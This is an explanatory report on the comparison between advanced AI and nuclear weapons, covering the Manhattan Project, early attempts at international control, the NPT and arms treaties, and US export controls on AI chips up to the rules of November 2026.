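# Advanced AI as a nuclear-scale technology: national approaches, the Manhattan Project comparison and proposals for arms control

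## The nuclear history and terms behind the AI debate

Government officials, people in the AI industry and scholars of international security often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear weapons. They use the comparison to argue about who should build the most capable systems, whom to keep away from them, and whether rival states could agree on limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and gives the usual reasons for doing so. Both technologies have peaceful and military uses, the worst harms from either could reach a whole society, and the contest over AI between the United States and China reminds many observers of the Cold War arms race.

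A government has reason to choose different policies depending on whether it sees AI as more like electricity or the bomb. If it sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, used across the economy, it will mostly want AI to spread and will regulate it much like other products. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act borrows from product safety law. If it sees AI as more like the bomb, it has reason to keep its best systems secret, deny rivals the inputs to build their own, fund a crash programme, threaten anyone who gets too far ahead, and seek a treaty verified by inspectors. Each of these policies has a nuclear precedent, and recent proposals for AI borrow from most of those precedents.

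Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train and run these models with large amounts of compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies them effectively has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot recall it after release. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive work. Since September 2026, however, US agencies have also used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as their official term for AI in general, including many systems that do not meet that definition.

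### Szilard and scientific secrecy

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, and this split, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. If every fission sets off two more, the eightieth generation alone splits about 10²⁴ nuclei, or nearly half a kilogram of uranium, and all eighty generations take less than a millionth of a second. In practice, no state can make a nuclear weapon without one of two fissile materials, uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest is slow and expensive. Plutonium-239 hardly exists in nature, but reactors make it from the more common uranium-238.

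The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in Britain, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. He saw the military implications at once, told few people, and in 1934 took out a secret patent, which he transferred to the British Navy. Katja Grace later investigated the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military in it, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, it remains unclear which of the two Szilard wanted.

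Otto Hahn discovered fission in Germany in December 1938 and published the result almost immediately. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes what followed. Szilard meant to ask the physicists most likely to think of a chain reaction to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him, and within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of it independently. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back his results, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two papers in *Nature* in March and April 1939, the second of which included a measurement of the neutrons that each fission releases. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed. According to Grace, the French publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.

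Szilard had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite works well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's efforts may not explain why the Germans never corrected this mistake, since Soviet physicists published correct results on graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans appear not to have noticed. Grace judges that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of its leading physicists disappeared from the journals.

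### The Manhattan Project

Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that a bomb was feasible. The letter's immediate result was a badly run advisory committee with very little money, though popular histories often start the American programme there. The push for a serious American effort came from Britain, where the government's MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb could be built. The head of the American committee filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Ord dates the major American commitment from September 1942, when the army put General Leslie Groves in charge and the project received top priority for supplies.

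A working bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Ord divides this period into about half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment that cost $15 million, and three years of major commitment that cost about $1.8 billion. The total was roughly $30 billion in 2016 prices. The Congressional Research Service (2009), which advises the US Congress, estimated $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. Estimates in modern money vary with the method of conversion, so share of the economy is a better measure. Ord and the Congressional Research Service both put spending in the peak year at 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). Spending that year was also 1% of federal outlays. Ord calculates that the entire programme cost only as much as nine days of the American war effort.

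Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing fissile material. The uranium separation complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of it and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, another 20%. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists designed the bombs, took 4%. About two thirds of the total paid for construction. The MAUD committee had guessed that a plant able to supply ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. The committee was much closer on the physics, though the explosion over Hiroshima was still about four times larger than it had predicted.

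The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, close to one in every thousand Americans. Poor conditions kept driving workers away, so around 500,000 people worked on it in all. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists. They cost little to hire, but no government could have found many more in the time available, however much it paid. Hitler had driven some of the best out of Europe.

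The federal government paid for all of this and owned the plants. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran them under contract, but they had no product to sell and no say in how the government would use the weapon. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act continued this arrangement in peacetime. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the whole complex from the army, and made fissile material government property.

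### Soviet espionage and the American monopoly

Secrecy held fairly well against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union, then an ally. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists gained access to it. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that it would produce plutonium fit for a bomb, two points they had missed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team at Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed design of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, a second Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, volunteered material that supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had sent. The FBI learned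 of Hall's spying in the early 1950s but never brought a case because a trial would have exposed its secret access to Soviet messages.

One Soviet estimate put the material the spies passed on at 10,000 typewritten pages. Most of the spies acted from conviction and took little or no money. Historians often estimate that they saved the Soviet programme one or two years, which is substantial but suggests that the Soviet Union would have had the bomb in the early 1950s anyway. Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible at all. Until someone had built one, any government that paid for a programme risked spending a fortune on nothing. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and Stalin immediately enlarged his programme.

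Days later the US government published an official primer on the project, the Smyth Report, partly to set limits on what scientists could discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. For the second edition, Groves had cut a sentence about an unexpected fault in the Hanford reactors. Soviet readers who compared the two editions noticed the omission and learned from it that the fault was important.

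The American monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own device. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) describes that device as similar to the Nagasaki bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years. Groves expected a much longer lead, largely because the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, and he thought Soviet industry too backward to use anything poorer. But low-grade ore is plentiful, and the uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany allowed the Soviet Union to start its first plutonium reactor about a year sooner.

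Groves's estimate still prevailed in Washington, less because of geology than because he controlled access to secret information. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951, shows how he used that control to win arguments, since he could always tell opponents that they did not know the facts. The secrecy also confused American military planners, who in January 1946 drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs when the United States had about seven. The American monopoly on the bomb brought little diplomatic benefit while it lasted. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more pliable, and he turned to the idea of international control after finding that it did not.

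### The attempt at international control

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had pressed for such control before the bomb existed. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks. Churchill refused. Ord believes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, while Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Bohr mainly gave the president the impression that he might be a security risk.

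The idea became American policy within months of Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations (UN) commission on atomic energy. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out what the United States should propose to the commission. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote the plan, which appeared in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

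The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work. As long as governments ran their own uranium mines and separation plants, inspectors would have to judge what each lawful plant was for, and its purpose could change from one month to the next. They proposed that states hand over every activity with a military use to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. The authority would own and operate all mining, refining and production of fissile material, and would do its own research, including weapons research, so that nobody could overtake it. States could still run power stations on fuel it supplied, under its licence and inspection. An outsider could then recognise cheating without knowing anyone's intentions, because a state running a uranium mine would be a violation in itself. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed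 and governments seized the plants in their territory, no state would start far ahead of the others.

The United States would transfer its material, plants and bombs in phases once the authority existed, and would keep making weapons until then. The consultants left open, probably on purpose, whether the UN would destroy the bombs or keep them. They also relied on the hope that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that it would still run a power station but would not readily explode. Within weeks, Groves and other critics attacked this as impractical, and later experience showed they were right.

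President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal, but Baruch was unwilling to simply present somebody else's plan. He opened on 14 June 1946 by telling the UN commission that it must choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His version left mining and refining largely to private companies and limited the authority's ownership to activities dangerous to world security. The consultants had relied on openness and co-operation, but Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for violators, including atomic attack. He also wanted to end the great powers' veto in the UN Security Council on atomic matters, so that no violator could block the penalties.

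The order of steps changed as well. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's, and the United States would give up little of its own until later stages. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, because Americans did not know how much uranium it had or how far its science had advanced. The plan required it to give up both before the United States had decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped at that point, having gained intelligence and kept its bombs.

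Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that took the opposite approach. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it alone would have had to take the first step.

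In public the two sides argued mostly about the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch was wrong to press the issue, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council's rules allowed. Moscow had stronger reasons to refuse. Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, believed he could catch up, and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American commitment was also weak. Many officials expected to keep their lead for years and preferred no agreement to one with real concessions, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating largely for appearances. That December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet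 Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better drafting or cleverer diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Their evidence is persuasive, though they warn that they know much less about the Soviet side than the American. The deeper problem, which recurs throughout arms control, was that inspection thorough enough to assure Washington that no secret programme existed would also have shown it where Soviet industry and defences were weak, while any inspection Moscow could safely accept would have been too limited to provide that assurance. This was harder to resolve in 1946 because only the United States had the weapon, so every possible first step favoured one side.

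### Mutual assured destruction and the hotline

With no agreement in place, the United States and the Soviet Union built more nuclear weapons. Together they had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In the same years, both the United States and the Soviet Union developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and then missiles that could carry it across the world in half an hour.

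Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh the act's benefits. Between nuclear powers, it depends on what survives a surprise attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and 100 are enough to ruin the other's cities. An attacker that destroys 80% of its enemy's warheads still leaves 200, enough to ruin the attacker's cities in return. To gain by striking first, it would have to destroy more than 90%, which submarines hidden at sea make nearly impossible. When both sides have a second-strike force, meaning enough surviving weapons to retaliate on this scale, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Extra warheads then add little, which put some limit on what either side could hope to gain from the arms race.

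MAD arose without a treaty, because neither side could eliminate the other's arsenal. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a tense deadlock that made a direct clash between the superpowers less likely but left them exposed to accident and miscalculation. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how serious that exposure was. Important messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive, and at times the two leaders resorted to public radio broadcasts to save time. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not the red telephone shown in films, because written text lowers the risk of a mistranslation or a hasty remark. Diplomats call a step like this, which limits no weapons, a confidence-building measure. Governments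 tend to agree on such measures more easily than on arms limits, because neither side has to give up any capability or let inspectors in.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards

By the 1960s the superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other states. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because agreement became possible only once the two powers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread. The Soviet Union had seen the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American superiority, whereas the NPT preserved the superiority of both powers over all other states.

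The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and promise not to help others get the bomb. All other members promise never to acquire it and to accept inspection. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI the nuclear-weapon states agree to pursue disarmament in good faith. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; all four have nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that their obligations apply immediately and are checked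 by inspectors, while the disarmament obligation has no deadline.

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that it stays peaceful. Its system of accounts and inspections is called safeguards. Each non-nuclear-weapon state declares all its nuclear material and keeps records of it. The agency audits those records, takes its own measurements, and uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

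The agency uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should cause alarm. This is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 80%, or two significant quantities. The agency also sets a time limit for detecting a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. It aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. The limit is three months for spent reactor fuel, which needs chemical treatment first, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

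At each plant inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60 should have 90. If inspectors measure 89.6, then 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is much less than a bomb requires and may be just measurement error. The method works less well at larger plants. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year, and an error of 1% there is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the agency also uses cameras, seals and resident inspectors at such sites.

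These checks cover material that a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in apparently good standing, had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust and soil for traces of undeclared work. The agency has no power to punish. If its board finds a state in breach, it can report the state to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states still hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

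Nuclear safeguards can work because of the same physics that made the Manhattan Project expensive. Fissile material is scarce, producing it takes large plants, instruments can detect its radiation, and the few kilograms needed for a weapon set a clear threshold.

### Limits on missiles and defences

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals by treaty with each other rather than submitting them to the IAEA. This began with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced their first agreements in 1972.

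| Treaty | Signed | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Ran for five years |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Never entered into force |
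| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrew in 2019 |
| START | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

The limit on defences was useful because a shield, though it harms nobody itself, can make striking first look survivable. By the earlier arithmetic, if 200 warheads survive a first strike and the attacker's interceptors can stop 150 of them, only 50 get through. The other side will then build more missiles to be sure of getting past the shield. By giving up all but a token defence, each government left its own population exposed and so removed one of the other's main reasons to build.

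Satellites can photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The SALT agreements therefore limited launchers, and each party promised not to hide them or interfere with the other's satellites. Neither side had to admit inspectors, the obstacle that had defeated the Baruch Plan, but both went on fitting more warheads to each permitted missile. Soviet leaders did not accept inspectors on their territory until the INF Treaty, more than forty years after Stalin had ruled them out. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, exchanged data twice a year, and told the other when it moved or changed its weapons.

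### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Little of this structure was still in force by the end of 2026. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) mentions roughly 3,500 warheads in reserve, in addition to the deployed warheads that the treaty limited. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

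On the day New START expired, President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty rather than an extension of what he considered a bad deal. President Putin had said the day before that both countries were free to choose their next steps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). No negotiations were under way. Russia has proposed that both sides keep to the old limits for another year. The United States wants talks that include China, whose arsenal is growing. A Chinese official said in April that his country had no interest in such talks because, he said, the state with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. In November Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found that New START still had no successor and doubted that arms control designed for two powers could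 work for three nuclear peers. France had announced an increase in its arsenal.

The NPT remains in force, and its members meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without a consensus document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure mainly to a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove commitments that would have bound them to specific disarmament steps. An early draft had also mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons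 and reducing the risks that new technologies add to them. According to the United Nations, both references were gone from the final version, which the conference president never put to the members for adoption.

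## 2017 to 2022: AI is declared strategic and chips are restricted

Governments began to call AI a matter of national strategy in 2017, when New START and the INF Treaty were both still in force. On 20 July that year, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for three dates. In the plan, the State Council called AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" and a new focus of international competition (DigiChina's English *Full Translation*, 2017).

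| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

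Most of the plan concerns the economy and public services, including farms, factories, courts and care for the elderly. The State Council also called for closer ties between civilian and military research, so that AI could support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. It made open-source sharing one of the plan's four basic principles, whereas governments keep bomb designs secret. It admitted that China still lacked high-end chips, key equipment and major original results in theory. The plan does not compare AI with nuclear weapons, and it mentions nuclear technology only in proposing that AI help run nuclear power stations safely. The State Council also called for AI to stay "secure and controllable", a theme that Chinese policymakers developed much further after 2023.

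Six weeks later Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Many news outlets reported this as a Russian ambition, but Fortune (2017) pointed out that in the same remarks he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. He also promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it already shared its nuclear technology. This early nuclear comparison was presumably to the reactors and fuel that Russia sells abroad, not to the bomb.

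American strategists were wary of the nuclear comparison at first. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon such as a nuclear device. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it and the president, went further in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In the opening of its report, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the commission wrote that "no comfortable historical reference" captured what AI would do to national security. It rejected the stealth bomber, the race to the moon and even electricity as parallels, and did not mention the atomic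 bomb there.

The commission's advice on chips nevertheless resembled nuclear non-proliferation. The microelectronics chapter of NSCAI's *The Final Report* urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reports that American regulators had long tried informally to keep China's chip industry two generations behind, and that the commission wanted to make this official policy. The commission also wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each to deny by default any request to export advanced chipmaking tools to China.

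### The chip controls of October 2022

Very few firms can make the chips that frontier models need. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Other essential tools come from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei's best chip of 2025 still used HBM from South Korean makers. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a Georgetown University policy brief by Khan, recommended export controls at such chokepoints, with the first goal of slowing China's construction of chip factories.

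On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, put such a policy into force. The October rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

For finished chips, the bureau set two thresholds, and an exporter needed a licence for China only if a chip reached both. One was a processing score:

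trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

The limit was a score of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale that year, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The other threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. That speed mattered because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which must constantly pass results to each other.

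Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections, which needed no licence because they fell below the limit on connection speed. A year later the bureau dropped the connection test and added a measure of processing power per square millimetre, to stop buyers from substituting a larger number of small, dense chips. ST&R's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the change, which took effect on 17 November 2023, as an effort to close loopholes.

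The restrictions on manufacturing went further. Exporters needed a licence to supply equipment to any Chinese factory that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, or memory chips above a similar standard. American citizens needed one to help such a factory, even if they worked for a foreign firm. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claimed authority over goods made abroad with American technology or tools, which allowed it to forbid a Taiwanese company to make a chip for a Chinese one. Japan and the Netherlands adopted equipment controls of their own in 2023.

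Supporters of chip controls hope to restrict AI by restricting chips, much as nuclear non-proliferation restricts the bomb by restricting fissile material. Algorithms spread through papers and conversation, and model weights spread as files, but chips are physical objects that come from a handful of factories and that customs officers can inspect. Hatz finds this reasoning in several of the frameworks she reviews. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" of 2024, takes its name from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Its member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips and other essential inputs from states that did not join. People who wanted to verify an AI treaty were later drawn to counting chips because of the same physical qualities.

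Chips still differ from plutonium in important ways. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a meaningful limit because of how bombs work, but no physical law makes a processing score of 4,800 dangerous. The bureau set it just below the score of Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip in wide use at the time. Chips also have ordinary uses that reactor-grade plutonium lacks, and they emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up. Unlike plutonium, they can be rented out and used over the internet, and much of the later history of the controls is an attempt to deal with this.

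### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The United States kept adding to the controls. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them to more goods made outside the country, and HBM became a controlled item in its own right. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued a much more ambitious worldwide scheme. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, divided countries into three tiers.

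The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, along with Macau, and the bureau would normally refuse exports to them. Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Brazil and the Gulf states, was in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined processing score of up to about 790 million through 2027, equal to around 50,000 H100s, and trusted data-centre operators could obtain more if they met security conditions. The rule also created the first export controls on model weights, which applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but not to open-weight models.

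This policy came closer than any other American chip policy to the bargain in the NPT. According to ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those willing to accept safety and security measures. It was also open to the complaint that states without nuclear weapons make about the NPT, because Washington alone decided who belonged in which tier. Hatz notes that critics make the same complaint about any scheme run by a club of technologically advanced states.

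Most exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the announcement followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies. No replacement came for a year and a half, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts had restated earlier guidance.

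### Sales to China and the rules of November 2026

Policy on direct sales to China, by contrast, became more permissive. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block that summer. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China during the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, which ended in July 2025.

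The Bureau of Industry and Security made a larger concession in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge each application to export certain chips to China and Macau on its merits, instead of presuming that they should refuse it. The change covered Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit. According to the text that the Federal Register released for inspection, a company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it sells for use in the United States, and may not divert factory capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

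Critics thought the concession was enormous. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The three million figure is hypothetical, not a count of actual sales.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia processors could still rent time on ones outside China, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. They might also try to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to buy these chips since 2023, wherever they operate. The retreat from the diffusion rule had left this requirement in doubt, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms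 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 the bureau addressed the rental of computing power with the rule now in force. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means a combined processing score above 12 million. By the arithmetic above, that is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B300s, a small fraction of a modern data centre. The bureau adds together data centres that share a workload, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work among sites. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

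Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the bureau named because chips might be diverted from there. American-owned buyers are exempt under certain conditions. The rule restores older licence requirements for many other countries, including the Gulf states, and finally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including the export category for model weights. With a licence, a Chinese firm may be able to buy H200s for use in China, but the new rule makes it harder for the firm to rent the same chips in Malaysia, where American officials could probably inspect them more easily.

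### Smuggling and Chinese chip production

Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 with its share of a server draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so this would be roughly a million H100s. House Democrats have demanded records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nobody has a reliable total for China's computing power, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute, or how firms evade the controls, unless it makes chip sellers and cloud companies identify their customers.

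China's own production is easier to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the figure is only 6%. The comparison probably overstates Huawei's share, because it uses performance on paper and Huawei's software is less mature.

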